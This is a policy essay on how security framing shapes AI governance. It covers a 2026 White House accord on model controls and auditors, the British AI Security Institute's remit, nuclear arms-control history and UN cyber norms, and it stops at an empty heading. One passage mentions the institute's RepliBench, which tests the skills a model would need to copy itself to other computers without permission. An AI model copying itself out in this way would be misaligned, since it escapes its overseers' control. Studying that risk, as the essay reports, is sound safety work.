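Security language can also weaken rules that stay in force by changing what counts as complying with them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes this argument about military AI and critical infrastructure.

A *risk tolerance* is how much risk a society will accept, and a *risk threshold* is the level above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the formal study of technological risk, recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people a year, roughly the level of risk that people accept in everyday life. In a country of 340 million, that would be 34,000 deaths a year, so the limit was not especially strict. It was useful because engineers could measure a reactor against it and the public could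 debate it.

Starr thinks that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risk and elected institutions should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies have taken over both jobs. They say companies and AI safety organisations justify rapid military adoption by invoking an arms race and speculative threats to human survival, while no legislature has settled how much risk is acceptable.

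In engineering, safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and engineers have to demonstrate this for a specific use. AI developers borrow terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but give them looser meanings, which some researchers call "safety revisionism". A military buyer may then think a model has passed the kind of scrutiny that an aircraft control system gets, when it has only done well on a set of test questions. Since military and civilian standards influence each other, weaker military assurance could spread to systems the public uses. It could also leave American forces with unreliable software that an enemy can exploit.

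The history in the paper counts against a simple version of its thesis. Starr developed these methods during a nuclear arms race and supported the use of the atomic bomb against Japan. Rivalry with the Soviet Union did not stop American engineers from setting strict procedures, so rivalry with China need not prevent them either. The paper may also present the nuclear era too favorably. Until Congress split it up in the 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, a conflict of interest much like the one the paper finds in AI companies.

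Older testing methods don't transfer easily to every AI system. An engineer can estimate how often a valve will fail because it has one job, but nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, which is why some of the newer tests exist. This is a much weaker reason for not using the older methods once an army has chosen a particular use, such as selecting targets, because testers then have a specific function to test. There is little excuse for holding that system to a lower standard than other military equipment.

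### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Statements in December name SpaceX, another Musk company, instead of xAI.

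The two-page accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
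4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but for now they create no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves.

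Supporters of security framing can point to the task force and deadlines that followed the accord. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and competition agency (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The accord had contained no dates, but on 3 December, after a meeting with the task force, the six companies accepted five deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance.

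These commitments vary in how firm they are and how easily they can be checked. Anyone can find out whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, at least if it names the firm. The minimum standards are harder to judge because they are internal. The board meeting is only an aim, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

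The accord also does not define who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is checking, or agree on a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai's company sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave this gap. Four weeks is also a short time to find an auditor who understands both frontier models and corporate controls.

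The accord closely matches Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint, because the companies whose models are under review will help write the standards. Trump defended self-policing partly by saying that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models, but governments inspect nuclear reactors, which are also complex.

The hacking incidents are a more obvious cause of these developments than security framing, and domestic politics probably helped. In a September poll reported by The Straits Times, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Midterm elections were five weeks away, and local opposition to data centres was growing. The president's alliance with the industry could also explain the accord's light terms, without any reference to China. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord, had given $25 million with his wife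 to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025.

The framing may have mattered more for the follow-up, since an administration that thought of AI only as a consumer product would hardly have asked its intelligence chief to chair the task force. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its report should be due around the beginning of February and should make it clearer whether that leads to firmer rules. If the report recommends a legal duty to carry out audits and disclose the findings, the case for security framing will be much stronger, but the headline suggests that the White House does not intend this.

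### Britain's institute changes its name

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models before and after release. The government's announcement covered risks from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to a complete loss of human control over AI. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had warned against excessive AI regulation. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the British government wanted to stay close to Washington.

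The change added a team, run jointly with the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry), to study how criminals use AI, including for fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks remained central. Bias and misinformation were missing from the new list of risks, and the government said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. Kyle nevertheless insisted that the institute's work would not change.

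The institute's work since then partly supports Kyle's claim. In April 2025 it released RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers without permission. That July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. Both concern accidents and loss of control, which English-speaking officials usually call safety. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covered cyber and biological abilities, but also people's use of chatbots for emotional support.

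Even the institute's work on misinformation did not stop entirely. In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 British participants, researchers at the institute and several universities found that the methods that made chatbots more politically persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Work on discrimination, in hiring or lending for example, is much harder to find.

The new name therefore narrowed the institute's remit less than critics feared, and may have protected its work on loss of control by presenting it as security work, which few politicians oppose. The change was worse for people whose main concern is unfair treatment by algorithms. It gave the institute no new authority over companies. The institute is not a regulator and has relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily.

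### Coverage, visibility and force

The revoked American reporting duty, the accord and the British institute have different strengths.

| | What it covers | Who sees the results | What binds companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty (revoked in 2025) | Training and safety tests of the largest models | The federal government | A legal duty based on defence powers |
| White House accord | Internal controls on model behaviour and on cyber, biological and chemical risks | The company's board committee | A signed pledge, with deadlines added later |
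| UK AI Security Institute | Misuse, loss of control and some social effects | The institute, and the public when it publishes | Voluntary agreements on access |

Companies have to do more under the accord than they did under Biden's order, because they must build controls and have someone check them. But the order let the government demand information by law. Under the accord, auditors report to the company's own board, and the terms don't require anyone to share the findings with the White House or the public. The British institute publishes the most of the three, although it has the least formal power.

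Here the results stay hidden mainly because companies keep control of them, although secrecy is a common worry about security-led regulation. The public learned of one security judgement from the December meeting. According to The Jerusalem Post, the White House statement repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but did not give the evidence for it.

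How much other countries can see of British and American oversight may matter more to them than how much it covers. A Chinese official can read the British institute's published findings about advanced models and dispute its methods, but can't tell whether an American company's audit was thorough. Under the accord's terms, the American government might not know either. Washington could improve this without a new regulator by asking the companies to send the task force each auditor's full report and to publish a summary of what the auditor examined, left out and found.

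## What does nuclear history show?

Both critics and defenders of security framing cite nuclear history. Critics point to the 1946 talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on international control of atomic energy, after which the two countries built rival arsenals. Defenders can point to the treaties the two countries signed between 1963 and 1972, when each still regarded the other as its main enemy.

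Two generalisations might explain the difference. One is that fear of the rival blocked control of nuclear weapons, while fear of nuclear war made it possible. The other is that governments accepted limits only after their arsenals had grown. If the second is right, restraining AI early would be difficult, however governments describe the technology.

### A speech for humanity, a plan for one country

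On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, told its members that they had to make "a choice between the quick and the dead". He also addressed them as "Fellow Citizens of the World" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). This was macrosecuritisation by a great power, because Baruch presented the weapon as the threat and humanity as what needed protecting.

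His proposal grew out of a report that a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal had finished in March. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the report's writers did not think inspections alone could stop countries from making bombs. They wanted a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own all the raw material and carry out every activity with a military use. Countries could still run power stations on fuel that the authority supplied. The authority would spread its own plants around the world, so that no country would gain too much by seizing the nearest ones if the arrangement collapsed. Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the plan notes that the authority would also do research, because an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats.

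The Acheson-Lilienthal report had deliberately left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Baruch made the proposal tougher by insisting on guaranteed punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called this "unrealistic". Zaidi and Dafoe think the quarrel over the veto was mostly irrelevant, because the only serious penalty for a great power would have been war.

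The order of the steps was a bigger obstacle. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and atomic facilities first, while the United States kept its bombs until the end and could withdraw once it had seen enough. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Russians had to show their only two cards before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. The Soviet counterproposal, which Andrei Gromyko presented five days after Baruch's speech, had the same fault in reverse, because the United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, with checks on compliance left until later. On 31 December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat it.

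Soviet officials had good reason to judge Baruch's offer by its terms, which protected an American nuclear lead, rather than by his language about humanity.

Secrecy also distorted American thinking about how long that lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. In 1944 two senior science officials had estimated that other countries would need four. Groves was confident partly because of a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. He refused to discuss it, so his colleagues couldn't point out its weaknesses. Truman believed Groves. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Officials who expected a long monopoly had little reason to bargain it away, and they had even less after news of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946.

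A fairer American offer would probably have failed too. Stalin was committed to building a Soviet bomb and would not admit foreign inspectors. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin followed the talks closely without necessarily wanting an agreement. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and was relying on the bomb to protect Western Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". The failure of the 1946 talks is therefore strong evidence that talk of a shared danger can't produce international control by itself, but much weaker evidence that national-security framing prevented it.

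### The peaceful atom

President Eisenhower made a smaller proposal in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953. He suggested that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissile material to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. Eisenhower spoke of two "atomic colossi" facing each other across "a trembling world", but his plan did not require either side to give up any weapons.

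Soviet diplomats correctly objected that peaceful reactors would also produce material for bombs, but they joined the negotiations anyway. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and to check that countries did not use its help for military purposes. Between the speech and the agency's founding, the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads to about 5,500.

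Rivalry probably did as much as fear of war to create the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each superpower wanted to win over other countries with reactors and training, and the United States wanted to look peaceful while it built more bombs. Supporters of security framing can fairly cite the agency as a lasting institution that grew out of self-interest. But the spread of civilian technology also helped weapons development. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

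*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes "Chips for Peace", a proposal that adapts Eisenhower's bargain. Participating states would regulate their most advanced AI developers, share the benefits widely and jointly deny essential inputs to countries that stayed out. The Indian test is a warning for any such scheme, because a supplier has little control over equipment after delivering it.

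### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American politicians began to warn of a "missile gap". Intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true number seems to have been four.

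This episode supports the critics of security framing more clearly than the Baruch Plan does. The fear of a rival rested on thin evidence, and the highest estimates came from the air force, which wanted missiles of its own. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles even though its officials had learned in 1961 that the gap was in their favour. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

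The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, shares the blame, because he had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In October 1961 a Pentagon official publicly revealed how far the Soviet Union lagged behind the United States. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year partly to narrow the gap.

### What followed the Cuban crisis

For thirteen days in October 1962, nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba seemed possible. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove similar missiles from Turkey. Messages between him and Kennedy took hours to arrive, so he had his final acceptance read out on Moscow radio. Zaidi and Dafoe mostly regard secrecy as an obstacle to cooperation, but they accept that it sometimes lets leaders make concessions that a nationalistic public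 would punish. The promise to remove the missiles from Turkey was a concession of this kind.

In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy had prepared Americans for the treaty with a speech about what they had in common with the Russians, in which he said that "we all breathe the same air".

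The crisis explains the timing of the test ban better than its content. Talks had begun in 1958, under pressure from a public afraid of radioactive fallout. A complete ban failed because the two sides could not agree on inspections to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. The partial ban allowed underground tests and needed no inspections, because other countries could detect open-air tests from outside. It also did little to constrain the armed forces. Kennedy won over his military chiefs by promising a vigorous underground programme, and the United States carried out about 700 more tests. Fallout declined, but weapons designers continued to improve warheads.

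The hotline was the first of a series of confidence-building measures. In 1971 the superpowers promised to warn each other of accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon. In 1972 their navies adopted rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other, and their officers kept meeting to review incidents even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had halted much other contact. From 1975, governments across Europe gave notice of large military exercises. These measures are the precedents for the planned US-China channel for AI incidents. They required no access to secret designs and little trust in the other side's intentions. They made accidents less likely to turn into wars, but did nothing to stop the growth of the arsenals.

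### Limits between equals

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognised five nuclear powers. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check their civilian nuclear material. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith about disarmament.

Ireland began campaigning at the UN for a nonproliferation treaty in 1958, but the campaign made progress only when the superpowers wanted a treaty too. The Soviet Union feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons, and the United States had just seen China test one. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from preventing other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Nine countries now have them, fewer than the 15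 to 25 that Kennedy feared there might be in the 1970s. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, because alliances also gave many countries a protector.

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first limits on their countries' main nuclear weapons. SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. The treaty restricted defences because a country with good ones might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation, and its rival would then build more missiles to get through. If both countries stayed exposed to attack, both could stop building missiles sooner.

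Each government also had reasons related to its rival. The United States had stopped adding launchers in 1967, while the Soviet Union was adding more than 200 a year, so a freeze suited Washington. But SALT I did not limit warheads, and the United States had begun to put several on each missile. The number of US strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s.

### Which fear, and when?

Deudney (2024) describes how a handful of great powers responded to a weapon that might end civilisation with a "giant spurt of rapid mobilisation". Nathan Sears tried to explain why. The abstract of his dissertation, reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, names three things that determine whether a national or a humanity-wide view of security wins among the great powers:

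- how stable the distribution of power is
- how much influence people with a stake in each view have at home
- what leaders believe about the threat.

Three conditions favoured the national view in 1946. The war had just overturned the balance of power, Groves had better access to Truman than the scientists who wanted international control, and neither Truman nor Stalin was convinced that the bomb had changed everything.

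It is harder to tell how well the theory explains success beyond that case, because specialists disagree about which attempts succeeded. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that applies Sears's work to AI, reports that Sears examined ten attempts to treat something as a threat to all humanity and found at least partial success in four: nuclear non-proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole. Sears's colleague Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention belongs on that list, because the Soviet Union broke it on an enormous scale. Belfield also thinks the limits on missile defence were an excellent example of great-power cooperation. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) concludes that every attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons has failed.

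The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is particularly hard to classify, because it can count as a success for humanity or as a bargain in which two rivals protected their own advantage. Lewis-Jones notes that national security and the security of humanity are often intertwined, as they clearly were in this treaty.

The first generalisation therefore needs changing. Fear of the rival worked against arms control when leaders thought they could get or keep a lead, as in 1946 and during the missile gap. By 1972 neither side expected to win, and the same fear made each want a limit on the other's missiles. This matches the distinction in an assurance game between leaders who prize victory and those who would settle for mutual restraint. Fear of war helped in 1963, mainly by getting leaders to finish talks that had already begun.

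The second generalisation, about the growth of arsenals, looks stronger. The American figures in this table are rounded from declassified totals, and the Soviet figures are outside estimates.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | What the superpowers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0 | Nothing |
| 1957 | 5,500 | 650 | An agency to promote and check civilian nuclear energy |
| 1963 | 28,000 | 4,200 | A hotline, and no tests above ground |
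| 1968 | 29,500 | 9,400 | A treaty against the spread of weapons to others |
| 1972 | 26,500 | 14,500 | Limits on their own launchers and missile defences |

But the size of the arsenals may not have been what mattered. The American advantage also shrank, from nearly seven to one in 1963 to less than two to one in 1972, and Zaidi and Dafoe list equal strength among the conditions that might have made a bargain possible in 1946. Satellites may also have mattered, because until 1960 neither country could reliably count the other's missiles without inspectors. The size of the arsenals, the balance between them and the ability to count missiles all changed within about a decade, so we can't tell from the Cold War alone which of them mattered.

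Some nuclear agreements did come early. Treaties of 1959 and 1967 barred nuclear weapons from Antarctica and from orbit before anyone had put them there. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences while there were still very few. Rivals can agree early to limit a weapon if neither has built many or expects to gain by having them.

The later treaties trimmed nuclear arsenals but did not abolish them. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's argument to explain why. According to its summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, there was no consensus about the danger when the bomb was new, and by the time there was, institutions had formed around the bomb that made it hard to give up. Many people also believe that nuclear deterrence makes major wars rarer but would make the next one far worse. Each generation then has a selfish reason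 to keep the weapons and pass the risk on to the next. If this is right, waiting for fear of AI to build up could make an agreement easier to reach but less ambitious.

### How to count a warhead

The IAEA works rather like an auditor. For each plant that handles nuclear material, inspectors calculate:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 100 kg. It should have 800 kg left. If inspectors find 794 kg, 6 kg are unaccounted for. A 1% measurement error on 800 kg is 8 kg, which could explain the gap but is also roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency considers enough for one bomb. The inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras.

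International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audits work best on material that a country has declared. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* that an Iranian opposition group, rather than the agency, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. The agency also cannot punish anyone. Its board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes.

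The superpowers needed a different method to verify limits on their own weapons. Under SALT I, each used satellites to count the other's missile silos and submarines, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Satellites can't show how many warheads a missile carries, so START I, signed in 1991, assigned each missile type a warhead count, such as ten for the largest Soviet missile. Inspectors could check that a missile carried no more warheads than its assigned count. They could also visit sites at short notice and, at certain factories, keep watch around the clock and search any vehicle large enough to hide a missile.

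New START, which took effect in 2011, counted the warheads actually on each missile. The host country told inspectors how many warheads each missile at a base carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to examine. Technicians first covered its warheads so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Moscow had accepted regular inspections on its territory only in the late 1980s, four decades after it rejected them in the Baruch Plan.

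New START's inspections worked well, but a dispute over a separate issue still undermined the treaty. Russia stopped the inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but neither could verify the other's compliance as well as before. The treaty allowed only one extension, which ran until February 2026.

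The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. From 1973 the Soviet Union ran a secret programme that employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues, and Western governments learned its scale only when scientists began to defect in 1989. This may be the clearest lesson in this history, because two powers agreed to ban a weapon before it had become central to their defence, as people hope to do with AI, and one of them cheated for almost twenty years.

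### How far the comparison with AI holds

Hatz's review covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, so it favours people who find the comparison useful, though Hatz also reports many objections. Hatz concludes that the comparison can be valuable even where the two technologies differ, because it provides concepts such as deterrence and warnings from failed approaches, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of using history as a source of ideas. Using it to predict, for example, that rivals will accept limits on AI once they fear it enough depends much more on whether the conditions are alike.

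Counting AI models would achieve little, because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, whereas a warhead remains one object between inspections. Many researchers would instead count advanced chips, much as the IAEA tracks uranium. Baker (2023) thinks this could make verification about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons. It helps that chips come from only a few suppliers. However, chips don't give off radiation that inspectors could detect, and hardware controls can't recall a model whose weights are already public.

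AI capability is also harder to measure than a nuclear arsenal. The negotiators of SALT I could agree on what a missile silo was, but two AI models trained on the same number of chips may differ greatly in what they can do, and a developer can improve a model after training it.

Zaidi and Dafoe identify a difference that could matter more than any of these. Once a country was certain that it could retaliate after an attack, extra warheads added little, so it could accept a limit without losing much. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. If no such point exists, the condition that made the 1972 agreements possible may never arise for AI as a whole, though it might for particular uses.

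Inspections have more drawbacks when a technology is in civilian use. In 1946 there was hardly any civilian nuclear industry for an international authority to take over, whereas businesses everywhere now use AI. Biotechnology may be a closer comparison. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Wasil and colleagues, the US government worried about exposing companies' secrets, and its ambassador argued that a country breaking the rules could still hide a weapons programme. Inspections of AI laboratories could face both objections.

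The early bombs also belonged to governments, which could order their own weapons laboratories to comply with a treaty, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI models.

Many of the reviewed works stress that AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima, so there is less agreement about its dangers. This difference may matter less than they suggest. The Baruch Plan failed less than a year and a half after Hiroshima. The nuclear agreements of 1963 followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which neither side used a nuclear weapon but both leaders came close to losing control of events. A frightening near miss might do more for AI diplomacy than a disaster, though no one could be sure that such a crisis would end safely.

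Nuclear history also weakens the hope that one country could keep a secret lead and use it to make AI safe. In another work Hatz reviews, Ord (2022) points out that Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, and concludes that ideas from an AI project with similar security would leak too, leaving little time for safety work at the end. Sharing safety methods is also difficult. Ding (2024) studied American efforts to help the Soviet Union, Russia and China with nuclear safety, and found that the more complex technologies required close technical contact and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Governments could probably exchange simple advice about testing AI long before they shared detailed methods for controlling it.

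The lesson about fair terms does not depend on how similar the technologies are. Boudreaux and colleagues warn that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage. If Washington asked China to open its data centres to inspectors while American chip controls stayed in place until the final stage, it would repeat the Baruch Plan's order of steps. Instead, each country could give up something of similar value at every stage. Zaidi and Dafoe think such a sequence is hard to design when the two sides disagree about how strong each of them is, and they probably would disagree about their strength in AI.

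## What does cyber diplomacy show?

Cyber operations are a closer comparison for AI than nuclear weapons. The software that tests a network's defences can also break through them, private companies own most of the networks, and inspectors can't count hacking tools as they count missiles. Governments also break into each other's systems constantly and in secret, whereas no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Governments have discussed the problem at the UN since 1998, which is long enough to compare what they promised with what they did.

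### How computer security became national security

A 1991 report by an American scientific board defined computer security as protecting data and systems from unwanted disclosure, change or destruction, and warned that a future terrorist might do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, see this as the start of a shift in which officials linked engineers' worries about bugs and intruders to the survival of the state and the economy. They describe cyber security as "computer security" plus securitisation.

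The Copenhagen School's 1998 book had dismissed the Pentagon's attempt to frame hacking as a security threat, saying it had no wider effects. By 2009 Hansen and Nissenbaum thought the attempt had clearly succeeded. Their evidence was mostly institutional: a presidential commission in 1996, a prominent place for cybersecurity in the Department of Homeland Security, a national strategy in 2003 and a NATO-backed cyber defence centre in 2008.

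Hansen and Nissenbaum describe three ways in which people securitise computers. The first, hypersecuritisation, is predicting a chain of disasters in which one attack brings down the power grid, the banks and the armed forces almost at once, although nothing of the kind has happened. Through everyday security practices, people link such scenarios to familiar trouble, such as credit-card fraud, and treat the careless user as a danger to everyone. Technification is presenting the issue as one that only experts can judge, which makes political choices look neutral. Hansen and Nissenbaum warn against confusing technification with desecuritisation, because handing an issue to engineers can end public debate about it instead of reopening it.

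The main case is Estonia. In 2007 the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, and attackers then knocked out the websites of the president, parliament and the two largest banks. Estonian officials spoke of national security and terrorism. NATO sent experts but didn't treat the attack as one that required its members to defend Estonia. Nobody had died, and nobody could convincingly trace the attack to the Russian state. The alarm still led NATO to adopt a cyber defence policy over the next year and create an authority to manage it.

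The catastrophic scenarios have long had critics. The Mercatus Center's *Beyond Cyber-Doom* questions how realistic they are and the policies they lead to. According to Henriksen (2019), in *The end of the road for the UN GGE process*, no cyberattack had killed or injured anyone by November 2018. Most of the damage came from theft, spying and disruption, which are harder to present as threats to survival and which governments also engage in themselves.

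### From a Russian resolution to eleven norms

Russia brought the subject to the UN in 1998, through the General Assembly committee on disarmament and international security. Its resolution, which passed without a vote, asked governments whether they should develop international principles for information and communications technologies (ICTs). Russia therefore framed the talks as a security matter from the beginning.

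For most of the next two decades, small groups of government experts did the work.

| Period | Forum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | Expert group | No agreed report |
| 2009–2010 | Expert group | A short report calling for more dialogue |
| 2012–2013 | Expert group | International law applies to cyberspace |
| 2014–2015 | Expert group | Eleven voluntary norms |
| 2016–2017 | Expert group | No agreed report |
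| 2019–2021 | Expert group and a rival working group open to all UN members | Both reaffirmed the norms |
| 2021–2025 | Working group open to all UN members | A permanent forum |

The 2015 group had experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia. WiredGov's *UN Norms* (2026) calls its eleven norms the "high-water mark" of the negotiations. They are set out in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Three of them mainly ask states to hold back:

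- They should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for unlawful cyber activity.
- They should not damage another country's critical infrastructure.
- They should not attack other countries' computer emergency response teams, or use their own teams for attacks.

The other eight mostly ask states to do something useful: cooperate on stability, weigh all the evidence after an incident, help prosecute criminals, respect human rights, protect their own infrastructure, answer requests for help, keep supply chains sound and encourage people to report software flaws.

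The infrastructure norm is the most important restraint, but its wording is weak. It covers activity that "intentionally damages" infrastructure or impairs its use, and only if the activity is "contrary to" the state's obligations under international law. The experts also explained that the norms don't prohibit anything international law allows. A government that considers its operation lawful can therefore say the norm doesn't apply. Each country also decides for itself which infrastructure counts as critical.

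The experts added some confidence-building measures, such as a directory of officials to contact in a serious incident. These required much less of states, which could take part without giving up any of their hacking tools.

### The breakdown of 2017 and what came after

The next expert group tried to explain how international law applies, but failed in June 2017. Its members could not agree on self-defence, the laws of war or countermeasures, which are normally unlawful steps that a state may take in response to another state's unlawful act. Cuba's representative accused some countries of trying to "convert cyberspace into a theater of military operations". Russia and China reportedly objected too. According to The Cipher Brief, they feared that the United States would use the text to justify retaliation.

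Legal specialists criticised these objections. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) argued that no international lawyer could deny that these rules covered cyberspace, so the objectors must have had political motives. Henriksen also finds Cuba's position on self-defence hard to accept, because the 2015 group had already reported that the UN Charter applied in full. The objection to the laws of war surprised him less, since the group had deliberately avoided naming them.

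The objectors were in effect complaining about security framing. If an intrusion counts as an armed attack, a powerful country gains a reason to hit back, perhaps with missiles. This worry is reasonable, but China was poorly placed to raise it because its 2015 military reorganisation had just put cyber operations on the same level as the other branches of its armed forces. Leaving out the laws of war removes a justification for hitting back, but it also removes protections for civilians and hospitals.

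The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Year in Review* reports two explanations of the collapse. In one, the experts had agreed on about 95% of the text before Cuba refused at the last moment. In the other, the American, Russian and Chinese views of conflict in cyberspace were too far apart for any deal. The second explanation implies that the talks would not recover, but they did.

In 2018 the General Assembly approved two rival processes. Russia sponsored a working group open to every UN member, and the United States sponsored another small expert group. Both groups finished by consensus in 2021 and endorsed the same eleven norms, although many diplomats had expected two competing sets of rules. The expert group, which included Russia and China, even mentioned the laws of war. The global talks survived, but some of the shift towards regional agreements and a fragmented system that Henriksen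 had predicted also happened. For example, Canada and China pledged not to steal trade secrets, as IT World Canada reported at the time of the breakdown.

The UN cybersecurity talks survived partly by avoiding hard subjects. According to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, the working group's final report of July 2025 recognised commercial spyware as a threat to peace, but negotiators had already dropped proposals to oversee it. Western governments wanted to carry out the existing norms, while others wanted new ones. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* adds that the EU and several developing countries wanted to prioritise threats from AI, but the United States and Israel opposed detailed work on them as outside the group's mandate. All sides could accept a permanent forum for further talks, called the Global Mechanism.

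### What the permanent forum did in 2026

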